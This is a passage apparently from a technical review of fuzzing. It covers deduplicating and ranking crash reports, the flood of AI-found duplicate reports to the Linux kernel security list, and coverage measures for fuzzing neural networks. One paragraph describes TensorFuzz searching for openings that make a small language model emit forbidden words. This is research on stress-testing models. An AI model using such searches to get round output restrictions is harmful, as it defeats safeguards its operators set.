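
| Method | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure | F-measure, ten programs with several bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | 98 | 94 | 94 | 92 |
| DeFault (rewritten) | 82 | 97 | 82 | 74 |
| Stack hashing | 98 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| Igor | 78 | 83 | 72 | 68 |

DeFault got a perfect score on all four single-bug programs, but it tends to make too few groups, and a tool that put every crash in one group would also get a perfect score on them. With those programs excluded, DeFault's score drops below that of stack hashing, while GPTrace still scores well above both.

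GPTrace and stack hashing have the same average purity, so almost all of GPTrace's lead comes from splitting each bug's crashes into fewer groups. In exif, a program with a single bug, stack hashing made 121 groups and GPTrace made one. Herter and colleagues counted about 25 unnecessary groups per bug for stack hashing and 0.8 for GPTrace. Each bug shared a group with 0.7 other bugs on average under GPTrace, compared with 0.5 under stack hashing, but for most testers the large drop in unnecessary groups easily outweighs this slight increase in merging.

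Igor's low score is hard to interpret. In their own tests, with 15 minutes of fuzzing per crash, Jiang and colleagues got F-measures between 77 and 100, averaging 93 over ten programs. The two teams labelled some bugs differently. For example, in the MP3 test of SoX, an audio tool, Herter and colleagues counted seven bugs and Jiang and colleagues counted four. But both teams counted three bugs in tiff2pdf, an image converter, and Igor scored 98 there in Jiang and colleagues' test but 56 in Herter and colleagues'. Differences in the sampled crashes or in how each team ran Igor may explain this gap. Until the cause is known, the comparison is weak evidence that Igor's approach is worse.

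The programs are also well known, so the language model's training data may have covered them and even their bugs. GPTrace might do less well on private code.

### A program that defeats every method

All four methods did poorly on xmllint, a tool that checks XML files. Its crashes involve long runs that differ only slightly, even when the bugs are different.

| Method | Groups for xmllint's 8 bugs | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure |
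|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igor | 4 | 70 | 98 | 76 |
| DeFault (rewritten) | 1 | 79 | 100 | 75 |
| GPTrace | 22 | 83 | 74 | 68 |
| Stack hashing | 825 | 84 | 18 | 28 |

DeFault scored higher than GPTrace even though it put every crash in one group, which does not help a tester tell the bugs apart. A purity of 79% for a single group means that one bug caused 79% of the crashes, so the other seven bugs barely affect the score. GPTrace also made a single group when Herter and colleagues left out the sanitizer reports, and its F-measure rose from 68 to 74. They still recommend using all three texts, since 22 groups are more useful to a tester than one.

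Although stack hashing split the crashes into 825 groups, its purity was 84%, so about one crash in six was in a group where a different bug was more common. These crashes had exactly the same stack trace as crashes from another bug, so no finer comparison of the traces alone could have separated them.

### Choosing a method

GPTrace is the most practical place to start with a collection of several hundred thousand crashes, because it needs only stack traces and sanitizer reports, which are easy to collect. Herter and colleagues estimate that Igor would need almost 4,000 processor hours for the fuzzing step alone on the same collection. Igor makes more sense for a smaller set of crashes if the program reaches each bug by many different routes, there is probably more than one bug, and processor time is plentiful.

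Herter and colleagues didn't test the two methods that change the program, because FuzzerAid's code isn't public and they considered handwritten templates impractical for everyday fuzzing. But when a tester can rebuild the program and most of the crashes are null pointers or overflows from copying data, a rough fix gives better evidence than any comparison of reports. The tester can also check GPTrace's groups by making a rough fix for one crash in a group and rerunning the others. Any that still crash may come from a second bug. FuzzerAid's approach suits C programs whose bugs don't fit a template, and it gives developers a program of a few hundred lines to debug instead of the whole code.

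Language models can also try to diagnose crashes. *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (2026) describes STITCH, a fuzzer in which a model investigates each crash, writes a report on its probable cause and marks it as a duplicate if an earlier report gives the same cause. A wrong diagnosis could hide a bug, so testing the diagnosis with a rough fix would be useful here too.

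Some users need consistency more than accuracy. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* accepts that it may count one bug several times, because a bug can have several crash signatures, but it counts a crash only if three runs in a row give the same signature. This is reasonable for a benchmark because every model is treated the same way.

GPTrace chooses the fewest groups because each extra group adds work for a person, and if two bugs share a group, the second should turn up again after developers fix the first, as syzbot's merged memory leaks did. This works less well for a rare bug, which the fuzzer may take weeks to hit again. A tester can reduce this risk by keeping every crashing input, not just one per group, and rerunning them all after each fix.

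## Dividing the search and ordering reports for reviewers

Even after good grouping, a project may have more reports than its developers have time to read. *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (Chen, Groce and colleagues, 2013) mentions several compiler developers who stopped using the fuzzer Csmith while it was still finding bugs, because sorting its output was no longer worth the effort. Fixing the known bugs first wasn't realistic. GCC, a widely used C compiler, had 2,403 open bugs in November 2012, and the median one was well over two years old.

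Chen and colleagues rank the failures instead of grouping them. If the failures come from ten bugs, the first ten reports in a perfect ranking each come from a different bug. A reviewer can stop at any point and will have seen about as many different bugs as possible for that number of reports.

### Showing the most different report first

Their method, furthest point first, always picks the report that is least like those the reviewer has already seen:

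1. The tool starts with any report.
2. For each remaining report, it finds the distance to the nearest report already in the list.
3. It adds the report for which this distance is largest, then goes back to step 2.

Take five made-up reports. A and B come from one bug, C from another, and D and E from a third. The tool has only the distances between them, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
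|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose the list starts with A. E is furthest from A, so it comes second. Of the rest, B is 0.1 from A, C is 0.3 from A, and D is 0.2 from E. C therefore comes third, although D is much further from A than C is. The full order is A, E, C, D, B, and the first three reports show all three bugs. Three reports picked at random would do so only 40% of the time.

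The same procedure can move known bugs down the list. If developers know the bug behind D and E, they can enter E as already seen. The order is then A, C, D, B, so reviewers reach both unknown bugs before D, the other report of the known one. Chen and colleagues tested this on SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox, by treating half of its bugs as known and entering up to five examples of each. Reviewers would have reached the new bugs sooner than with a ranking that ignored the examples, though not as soon as if someone had removed every report of a known bug.

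### Measuring the distance

One compiler bug may depend on an unusual data type in the test program, and another on a large number of variables. Chen and colleagues could not tell in advance which differences between reports would matter, so they tried many measures, alone and in combination.

Some measures compare two texts by the smallest number of characters you would have to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Dividing this number by the length of the longer text gives a distance between 0 and 1. "Crash" and "clash" differ in one letter out of five, so their distance is 0.2. Chen and colleagues applied this to the test programs, the compiler's error messages and the output of Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors.

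Other measures count things, such as how often each word appears in the test program, or how often the compiler ran each of its functions or lines. Each report becomes a list of numbers, and the distance between reports a and b is:

`distance = √( (a1 − b1)² + (a2 − b2)² + ... )`

Before calculating this, the tool reduces the weight of common items. It divides each count by the report's total and multiplies the result by log(all reports / reports containing the item). With natural logarithms and 1,000 reports, a function that ran in ten of them gets a factor of 4.6, and one that ran in 500 gets 0.69. A function that ran in all of them gets zero, because it can't help tell reports apart.

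Chen and colleagues fuzzed old versions of GCC and SpiderMonkey for several days each. They identified the bug behind each failure using later fixes and a good deal of manual work. The last column below compares how many reports a reviewer has to read to see every bug under the best ranking and under a random order.

| Failures | Found | Left after shortening and removing copies | Bugs | Improvement |
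|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC crashes | 2,501 | 704 | 11 | 32 times |
| GCC wrong code | 1,298 | 1,275 | 35 | 2.6 times |
| SpiderMonkey, all kinds | 2,603 | 1,749 | 28 | 4.6 times |

The first 15 reports in the GCC crash ranking covered all 11 bugs, whereas a reviewer reading in random order would need 491 reports to see them all. For SpiderMonkey, the first 15 ranked reports covered 11 bugs, compared with about five for 15 random reports. The early part of the list matters most in practice because John Regehr, one of the researchers, expects a person to read perhaps 10 or 15 reports. In the post *Fuzzers Need Taming*, Regehr says that ranking roughly doubles the number of bugs found in that range.

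The method did worst on wrong-code bugs, where GCC finishes normally but produces a program that behaves incorrectly. A reviewer had to go through 460 reports to see all 35 of these bugs, compared with 1,204 in random order. These failures are the most similar to those of a neural network because they produce no crash message. Comparing wrong-code failures by which functions the compiler had run worked best. For the GCC crashes and for SpiderMonkey, the best measure combined the text of the test program with the text of the error output.

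These results come from the best of dozens of measures, which Chen and colleagues could identify only because they knew which bug caused each report. The choice of measure hardly mattered for GCC crashes, since a reviewer would see every bug within 90 reports with all but five of the 63 measures. Every measure also beat a random order for wrong-code bugs. But seven measures did worse than random on SpiderMonkey, so someone applying the method to a new program could choose a bad measure without realising it.

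The ranking also depends on short test programs. The originals were often over 100 kilobytes, nearly all of it unrelated to the bug. Automatic shortening cut them to between 68 and 243 bytes on average, and many GCC crash tests became identical. When Chen and colleagues ranked the original SpiderMonkey tests, a reviewer using even the best measure would have had to go through 2,276 of the 2,603 tests to see every bug.

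Shortening can also change which bug a test triggers. This happened to 23% of the SpiderMonkey tests but to very few of the GCC tests, possibly because SpiderMonkey had more bugs in basic features that a shortened program could trigger. If only one test triggers a rare bug, shortening that test could make it trigger a common bug instead, so the originals are worth keeping.

### Ranking or grouping

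An alternative is to group the reports and show the reviewer one from each group, but then a person or a formula has to choose the number of groups. Igor uses the silhouette score for this. For the five reports above, the score is 0.70 for two groups, {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and 0.54 for the correct three. Igor would therefore group C with A and B, and a reviewer who picked one report at random from that group would miss C's bug two times in three.

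Ranking reports doesn't require this decision. If C had looked even more like A, it would have come fourth instead of third, and the reviewer would have found its bug one report later, whereas a merging error hides the bug from anyone who reads only one report per group. But a delay is harmless only if the reviewer keeps reading. A reviewer who stopped after 50 wrong-code reports would have missed the bug that first appeared at number 460.

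Chen and colleagues first tried grouping the reports with X-means, an algorithm that sets the number of groups automatically. At best it found 20 of the 35 wrong-code bugs, and it always missed at least three of the 28 in SpiderMonkey. Grouping the SpiderMonkey reports by the functions run took 228 seconds, while ranking them took ten. Chen and colleagues suspect that X-means handles lone reports badly, and many bugs in a fuzzing run appear in only one report. Regehr acknowledges that another grouping algorithm might do better. GPTrace can leave an unusual crash in its own group, which avoids at least part of this problem, so the 2013 result is not strong evidence against newer tools.

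Ranking puts an odd-looking report of a common bug near the top, which wastes a reviewer's time. It also doesn't show how many bugs there are or which reports come from the same bug, so a developer who has fixed one bug can't tell which other reports to close. Regehr notes that you can turn a ranking into groups by assigning each remaining report to the nearest of the first few.

The two methods can also work together. In the earlier example of a group with 10,000 crashes from a common bug and two from a rare one, furthest point first should put one of the rare crashes near the top of the list if they look different from the others. This is practical even for large collections because the tool only compares each crash with those already in the list. Choosing 15 reports from 300,000 takes about 4.5 million comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 45 billion.

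### Giving each agent a different file

Ranking and grouping deal with duplicates after they have been found. Dividing the search so that fewer arise takes less work. In the search that found the FFmpeg bug, Carlini and colleagues gave many copies of Claude Mythos Preview the same short instruction to find a vulnerability, but told each copy to focus on a different file. They said they did this to find more varied bugs and avoid finding the same one hundreds of times.

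The model also rated every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the agents searched the files from highest rating to lowest. A file that only defines constants would get a 1. A file that processes raw data from the internet or checks users' passwords might get a 5.

Another copy of the model then checked whether each reported bug was real and interesting, which removed valid bugs that would affect almost nobody. Professional security reviewers examined the most severe of the remaining bugs before anyone contacted the software's developers. In 198 reports, the reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. Because the reviewers saw only the bugs that the model rated most severe, we can learn little from these figures about serious bugs that it rated too low.

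Two agents assigned different files could still report the same bug, because a fault in one file can cause a crash in another, as it did in SQLite. The checking agent was asked whether each report was real and interesting, which would not by itself catch a repeat.

The ratings can also concentrate the search on the highest-rated files. If the money runs out before the agents reach the files rated 2, they will miss any bugs there. A low rating may be wrong, because a bug like FFmpeg's mismatch between a 16-bit table and a 32-bit counter can depend on declarations in a file that looks harmless. A tester could reduce this risk by reserving some runs for files picked at random. The concentration is likely to be worse when many people search the same project independently, because those who use the same model will probably get similar ratings and start with the same files.

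### Duplicates on the Linux security list

Nobody assigns files to the people who search the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities. They report bugs to the developers, and until 2026 they usually copied in a private security list so that developers could prepare a fix before attackers learned of the bug. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, described how AI tools affected the list in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in April. About two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. Over the next year this rose to perhaps ten a week, with the increase made up entirely of worthless AI-generated text. From the start of 2026, the list received five to ten reports a day, or 35 to 70 a week if that rate held every day.

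Most of these newer reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them. They also received duplicates every day from people who had found the same bug with the same or slightly different tools. Tarreau said this had never happened before.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" in his 17 May announcement of a test version, *Linux 7.1-rc4* (Torvalds, 2026). He blamed "enormous duplication" by people using the same tools. Developers were spending their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier. Torvalds argued that private reporting made this worse because people couldn't see one another's reports.

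In patches to the kernel's documentation that month, Tarreau (2026) stopped asking experienced reporters to copy in the security team on every report and told anyone who had found a bug with AI to treat it as public. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* explains that several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day", citing the security team's experience but no figures. It also asks reporters to check that the bug still exists in a recent version, since many reports concern bugs already fixed.

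Another rewrite of the rules followed in late November, during work on Linux 7.4. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the new rules split an AI-assisted finding in two. The fix and a description of the problem go to the public lists, where other researchers can see them. The full report and the reproducer (the code that triggers the bug) go privately to the maintainers. The public fix must not explain how to exploit the bug. An attacker may still work that out from the fix, but keeping the fix secret would give little protection if several people found the bug on the same day.

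The new rules also limit how much one person can send at first. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) explains that newcomers must send a single report and wait until someone confirms it is in good shape before sending more. Maintainers will probably drop a report if its sender leaves their questions unanswered for more than seven days. The one-report limit saves reading time because a newcomer whose tool has produced 50 findings can't send them all at once, but 50 newcomers could still each send the same bug as their first report.

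At least some of the added reports described distinct bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel versions, published a chart of how many vulnerabilities with CVE numbers developers had fixed in each release. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report on the chart, gives an average of about 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19. The count passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2. The number of fixes roughly tripled while reports to the security list grew more than tenfold. Duplicates may explain part of the gap, but so may ordinary bugs that people wrongly sent to the list. Many fixes also never started as a report there.

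The pressure may now be easing. In November, Torvalds suggested that the worst of the flood of AI-prompted patches might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). But he was talking about patches, and he said this before the latest reporting rules, so his remark can't show whether those rules reduce duplicates.

### What repeated discovery reveals

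Duplicate reports may help reviewers decide what to handle first. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026), a thread on a public security mailing list, a vendor writing from its sales address said that any duplicates would be "a good signal for prioritization". This is a better argument than the vendor's claim that it had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate, which is weak evidence against what Tarreau and Torvalds saw on the kernel list.

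If three researchers find the same bug in a week with tools that anyone can buy, an attacker with those tools can probably find it too. The kernel's rules rest on the same reasoning. Jeremy Stanley, the maintainer who had started the discussion in April, reasoned similarly. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any bug that a language model had found, and to give up on keeping such bugs secret. To use this information, a project still has to group duplicate reports, but it should record how many people found each bug before closing the extra copies. The count measures how easy a bug is to find, not how much damage it can do.

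Ordering bugs by this count nearly reverses the order given by furthest point first. It puts the bugs that everyone finds at the top, which suits a team trying to fix them before attackers use them, while furthest point first suits a team that wants to learn how many different things can go wrong.

With the Good–Turing estimate, the counts could also indicate how much the current tools have left to find. If 100 AI-assisted reports cover 60 bugs, 45 of which have one report each, the chance that the next report shows a new bug is about 45 in 100. If a later 100 reports include only ten bugs that nobody has reported before or since, the chance has fallen to about one in ten. This would apply only to bugs that these tools can find, and only while people keep reporting bugs independently. A researcher who sees a fix on a public list has little reason to report the same bug again, so the kernel's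 new process should reduce the number of duplicates and the information they provide.

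## Defining coverage for a neural network

A coverage-guided fuzzer needs a quick way to tell whether a run did something new. AFL checks which jumps the run made between blocks of code, but a neural network makes nearly the same jumps on every input. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers proposed several measures that use the numbers inside the network instead. Later work still starts from these measures. For example, *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) reviews them for use on language models.

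### Why code coverage says almost nothing

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. A typical unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and applies a simple function. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The unit's output is called its activation.

The computer calculates a whole layer at once by multiplying tables of numbers. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) points out that the underlying code may have many branches, but many of them depend on the size of the tables, which the network's design determines. A photograph of a cat and a photograph of a lorry therefore tend to take the same branches and differ only in the values calculated. Some large language models send different inputs through different blocks of units, but within each block the inputs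 again tend to take the same branches.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of each network's code, and for most of the networks a single input was enough. A fuzzer that kept only inputs reaching new code would therefore stop adding seeds almost immediately.

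### Counting active units

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A unit counts as covered once any test input makes its output exceed a threshold t:

`neuron coverage = units whose output exceeds t for at least one test input / all units`

The measure goes up when an input activates a unit that no earlier input activated. Pei and colleagues reasoned that different units tend to detect different features, such as a nose or the colour red, so activating more units tests more of what the network has learned. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, an average image activated about 84 of the 268 units. Two images of the same digit had about 74 active units in common, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that had run all of the code covered at most 33% of the units in any network.

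Their tool, also named DeepXplore, alters an input to increase this sum:

`(other networks' confidence in the original answer) − λ1 × (one network's confidence in it) + λ2 × (output of an inactive unit)`

The confidence terms push networks trained for the same task to disagree, and this disagreement serves as the oracle. The remaining term pushes an inactive unit towards its threshold, and the user sets λ1 and λ2 to balance these aims. A network's outputs usually change smoothly with its input, so DeepXplore can calculate which small changes to the pixels help most, something rarely possible with ordinary programs.

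The comparison with code coverage is loose. Code in a skipped branch doesn't run and can't affect the result, but a unit below its threshold still runs, and the next layer uses its output. With a threshold of 0.75, a unit that outputs 0.7 counts as inactive, but a weight of 10 would turn that output into a contribution of 7. Pei and colleagues note that a unit's influence shrinks with its output and disappears at zero. The comparison therefore works best for ReLU units with a threshold of zero.

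Even then, full coverage can leave serious mistakes untested. Suppose a network decides whether a robot should stop. Two sensors report how close the nearest obstacle is on the left and on the right, from 0 (far away) to 10 (touching). The robot should stop if either reading is above 4. The network has one ReLU unit per sensor, which passes on the reading unchanged, but the network has learned to stop the robot only when the two readings add up to more than 8.

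With a threshold of zero, readings of 7 and 3 activate both units, so neuron coverage is 100% after one input. The network correctly stops the robot. But readings of 5 and 1 add up to only 6, so the robot keeps moving even though an obstacle is close by on its left. If all pairs of readings are equally likely, the network makes this mistake 16% of the time. No further input can raise the coverage, so a fuzzer guided by it would keep none of the inputs that came closer to the mistake.

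When a network's layers have outputs in different ranges, Pei and colleagues rescale each layer so that its lowest output becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In the robot's network, the lower reading would then always count as inactive, so reaching 100% coverage would take two inputs, such as (7, 3) and (3, 7). These inputs would still not reveal the mistake.

### Dividing each unit's range

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with ranges. They ran the training data through the network, recorded each unit's lowest and highest output, and divided the range between them into k equal sections:

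`k-multisection coverage = sections that at least one test input reaches / (k × number of units)`

This measure goes up when a unit outputs a value in a section it hasn't reached before. Suppose both of the robot's units ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and k is 5. The readings (7, 3) reach one section for each unit, so coverage is 2/10, or 20%. If the fuzzer tried (5, 1) next, both values would fall in new sections, so the fuzzer would keep this input, which reveals the mistake.

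However, it might not get that far. The readings (1, 1), (3, 3), (5, 5), (7, 7) and (9, 9) reach all ten sections, and the network handles each pair correctly. These tests have already covered 5 on the left and 1 on the right, but never together. AFL has a similar weakness because it records individual edges but not the order in which a run takes them.

Ma and colleagues also proposed a measure for unusually high or low outputs:

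`boundary coverage = (units pushed above their training range + units pushed below it) / (2 × number of units)`

A stricter version, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the units pushed above their range, as a fraction of all units. Both measures go up for inputs unlike the training data. Neither would detect the robot's mistake, because it happens at ordinary readings.

They also compared units within a layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of units that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. A related measure, top-k neuron patterns, counts the different combinations of most active units that the test inputs produce across all layers. Unlike measures that treat each unit separately, this count can rise even when every unit in a new combination has been among the most active before.

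### Measuring distance from the training data

These measures count units or patterns, and none records how far apart two inputs' activations are. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) scored each input by how much its activations differ from those in training. They call this score surprise and calculate it in two ways.

One version estimates how densely the training inputs are packed around the new input's activations:

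`surprise = −log(estimated density of training activations at this point)`

The density is high where many training inputs produced similar activations, so surprise is high where few did.

The other version works only for networks that sort inputs into classes. It finds the closest training input that the network puts in the same class as the new input, and then the training input closest to that one in any other class:

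`surprise = distance from new input to same-class neighbour / distance from that neighbour to nearest other class`

Distances here are between activations. Suppose the robot's training data consisted of (1, 1), for which the network outputs "go", and (4, 5), for which it outputs "stop". The network wrongly outputs "go" for (5, 1), which is 4 away from (1, 1). The distance from (1, 1) to (4, 5) is √(3² + 4²), or 5, so the surprise of (5, 1) is 4/5, or 0.8. An ordinary "go" input such as (2, 1) has a surprise of only 0.2.

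To measure a whole set of tests, Kim and colleagues divide the scores from zero to an upper limit into equal buckets:

`surprise coverage = buckets containing at least one test input / all buckets`

This measure goes up when the tests include a new degree of surprise, so a high score requires inputs ranging from familiar to very strange. But inputs can be equally surprising for different reasons. The readings (1, 5) indicate a different danger, an obstacle on the robot's right, and also score 0.8. Adding them after (5, 1) would not increase the coverage, which is a serious defect for a tester who wants varied failures.

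The upper limit is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum. A traffic sign would be very surprising to a network that identifies animals, but testing the network on one would not be useful. Kim and colleagues chose the limits by hand. For the density version, they used 2,000 for a digit network, 100 for a network that classifies small photographs, and 5 for one of the steering networks.

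Comparing every test input with all the training data is also slow. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, released a version that took up to 97% less time. It still needs far more computation per input than AFL's check of a small table.

### Measuring spread and correlation

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that a layer is a better thing to measure than a single unit, because the units in a layer process an input together. Their measure, NLC, uses covariance, which shows how much two units' outputs vary together:

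`cov(i, j) = average of (output of i − mean of i) × (output of j − mean of j)`

The covariance of a unit with itself is its variance, a standard measure of spread. For a layer with m units, NLC ignores the minus signs, adds the covariances of all pairs, including each unit with itself, and divides by the number of pairs:

`layer score = sum of |cov(i, j)| over all i and j / m²`

The total score is the sum of the scores of all layers. It increases when outputs spread more widely or when the outputs of different units rise and fall together more strongly.

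For the five pairs of readings from (1, 1) to (9, 9), each unit has a variance of 8 and the covariance between them is also 8, so the score is (8 + 8 + 8 + 8) / 4, or 8. Adding (5, 1) lowers it to about 7.2, mainly because the readings no longer always match. A search that kept only inputs that raised the score would discard this one, although it is the first test that reveals the mistake. In a large layer, an unusual input may increase the spread of so many other units that the score still rises, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

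NLC's main practical advantage is that users don't have to choose a threshold or a number of sections. But it has no maximum, so you can't tell from a score how much is left to test. When Yuan and colleagues added ImageNet's test photographs to the training images, the score rose by about 6,000 on one network and 20,000 on another. Doubling every output in a layer quadruples that layer's score, so layers with large outputs can dominate the total.

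### How TensorFuzz works

TensorFuzz, the tool that Odena and Goodfellow built, follows AFL's basic loop but has a different test for whether a run is new:

1. The user supplies at least one valid input, which becomes a seed.
2. TensorFuzz picks a seed, strongly favouring those it has added recently.
3. It alters the seed. For an image it adds random noise to the pixels, and for text it inserts, deletes or replaces a character.
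4. It runs the network on the altered input and records the activations of the chosen units as a list of numbers, the activation vector.
5. It searches the stored vectors for the nearest one.
6. If the distance to that vector is greater than a threshold L, it keeps the input as a new seed and stores its vector.
7. It also checks the result with an oracle that the user supplies, and saves the input if the run failed.

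TensorFuzz measures Euclidean distance, as Chen and colleagues did to rank compiler failures. Suppose it has stored only (7, 3) for the robot and tries (5, 1). The distance is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, so it keeps the input if L is 2 and discards it if L is 3. TensorFuzz would report the mistake in either case, provided the oracle specifies when the robot should stop. The threshold determines only whether later inputs can start from (5, 1). Unlike AFL, TensorFuzz can use a failing input as a seed if its activations are new.

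Almost any change to an image changes some activation slightly, so keeping every vector that differed at all would not guide the search. The threshold filters out these small differences. It also lets the search progress gradually, since each new seed extends the region that later alterations can reach.

To save time, TensorFuzz uses an approximate search that may miss the nearest vector. The measured distance is then too large, and the fuzzer may keep an input that isn't new. AFL can make the opposite error when two edges share a byte, treating a new run as old. Networks may also give slightly different results on two runs of the same input, for example because the hardware adds numbers in a different order. If the difference is large enough to count as new, TensorFuzz keeps the input twice.

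### What TensorFuzz found

Numerical errors can be detected without human judgement. A calculation such as zero divided by zero returns a special value, "not a number", which can spread through the rest of the network. Odena and Goodfellow trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and deliberately wrote one formula badly so that numerical errors could occur. The network reached 98% accuracy, and no image in MNIST triggered a numerical error. TensorFuzz found an input that triggered one in each of ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

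They also tested whether reducing the precision of a network's numbers changes its answers. Developers reduce precision to make networks smaller and faster. They trained another digit network with 32-bit numbers and made a 16-bit copy. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then altered test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, and looked for disagreements. It found disagreements for 70% of the images it started from. Random search with the same number of alterations found no new ones.

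| Failure | On existing images | TensorFuzz | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | None in MNIST | Found in 10 of 10 runs | Found in 0 of 10 runs |
| 32-bit and 16-bit copies disagree | 0 of 10,000 | Found from 70% of starting images | No new disagreements |

These results are clearly better than those of random search, but they come from small networks and easy tasks. Odena and Goodfellow had also deliberately made the numerical error possible. They argue that gradients, which DeepXplore uses, might not help find such errors because there is no obvious way to measure how close a number is to being "not a number". A search that pushed the network's outputs to extreme values might still find some of these errors, but Odena and Goodfellow did not test one.

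The 70% figure may also overstate how serious the disagreements are. Reducing the precision should change each output only slightly, so the two copies probably disagree only where the original gave two digits nearly equal scores. A change of 0.4 is also easy to see if pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, as they often do. Odena and Goodfellow say that nearly all images within this limit still show a clear digit, but they give no count.

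In a third experiment, TensorFuzz and random search each looked for openings that would make a small language model trained on Shakespeare produce any of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of the words, and random search got it to produce one. Both also made it repeat words. Each method was run only once, so chance could explain much of the difference.

The later conference version, *TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019), addresses part of the objection about planted errors. It reports finding broken loss functions, the formulas that measure a network's errors during training, in popular GitHub projects. *DeepHunter* (2019), which presents another fuzzer, reports finding four times as many defects as TensorFuzz after the precision of MobileNet, an image network, was reduced. It did so using measures based on unusually high or low outputs.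 In the same tests, choosing varied seeds helped more than TensorFuzz's rule of choosing recent ones.

### The choices that the user has to make

AFL's definition of new coverage works on most programs without adjustment. For a network, the user has to decide which layer to watch, how to measure differences, how large a difference counts as new, and how the fuzzer may alter inputs. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) describe the main difficulty in *NPC*. A measure that is too coarse misses differences in how the network reaches its decisions, while one that is too fine requires a huge number of inputs that mostly do the same thing.

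The results below show both problems. LeNet-1 is a digit network with 52 units, and VGG-19 and ResNet-50 are larger image networks.

| Measure | Network | Setting | Test inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | LeNet-1 | Threshold 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Neuron coverage | LeNet-1 | Threshold 0.75 | 10,000 | 57.7% |
| Top-k patterns | LeNet-1 | k = 1 | 10,000 | 76 patterns |
| Top-k patterns | LeNet-1 | k = 3 | 10,000 | 3,716 patterns |
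| Top-k patterns | VGG-19 | k = 1 | 5,000 | 4,999 patterns |
| TensorFuzz's distance | ResNet-50 | L = 10 | 10,000 | 55 new groups |
| TensorFuzz's distance | ResNet-50 | L = 50 | 10,000 | 9 new groups |

Sekhon and Fleming (2019) report the result for two inputs in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*. They generated both images with DeepXplore and found many more failures after coverage had reached 100%. Odena and Goodfellow cite a similar result from *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and Kroening, 2018), where 25 random digit images covered nearly all the units of a network. A fuzzer that uses such a measure soon stops adding seeds, and the tester could easily mistake this for thorough testing.

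VGG-19 shows the opposite problem. Almost every photograph produced its own pattern, so a fuzzer would keep nearly everything it tried, and its choice of seeds would be hardly better than random. The tester can check for both problems before the search by running a few thousand ordinary inputs and counting how many the fuzzer would keep. If it would keep only the first few dozen, or almost all of them, the setting is probably wrong.

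A setting that works on one network may fail on another. Yuan and colleagues, who measured the distance groups in the table, used a threshold of 10 for a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs in ten classes. They had to raise the threshold a hundredfold for the same design trained on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, because at 10 every input would have formed its own group.

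The choice of layer can matter just as much. Kim and colleagues tested how well surprise separates ordinary digit images from adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to make the network give a wrong answer. For one method of making these changes, the density version scored 99.6% with an early layer and 38% with the last hidden layer. Guessing would score 50%. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results with only the last layer or the one before it, but they say choosing layers still takes trial and error.

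TensorFuzz uses Euclidean distance, which squares the difference in each unit's output, so a few units with large outputs can hide changes in many units with small ones. Rescaling the outputs first would reduce this effect, but might also make random variation in unimportant units look like new behaviour.

The permitted alterations determine which failures the search can find. Pei and colleagues let DeepXplore brighten or darken a whole image, or cover parts of it with black rectangles to imitate dirt on the lens. For Android malware, it could add entries to an app's list of permissions and components but not remove any, so that the app would still work. Tighter limits make the altered input more likely to be realistic and to have the same correct answer as the original. But a search that can only darken images cannot reveal that a network fails when a road sign is tilted, whichever coverage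 measure guides it.

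## Deciding whether two model failures are the same

A developer sorting crashes has a clear sign that the program failed, a record of where it stopped and, eventually, a small fix that stops some crashes and not others. For a neural network, each of these is missing or much weaker.

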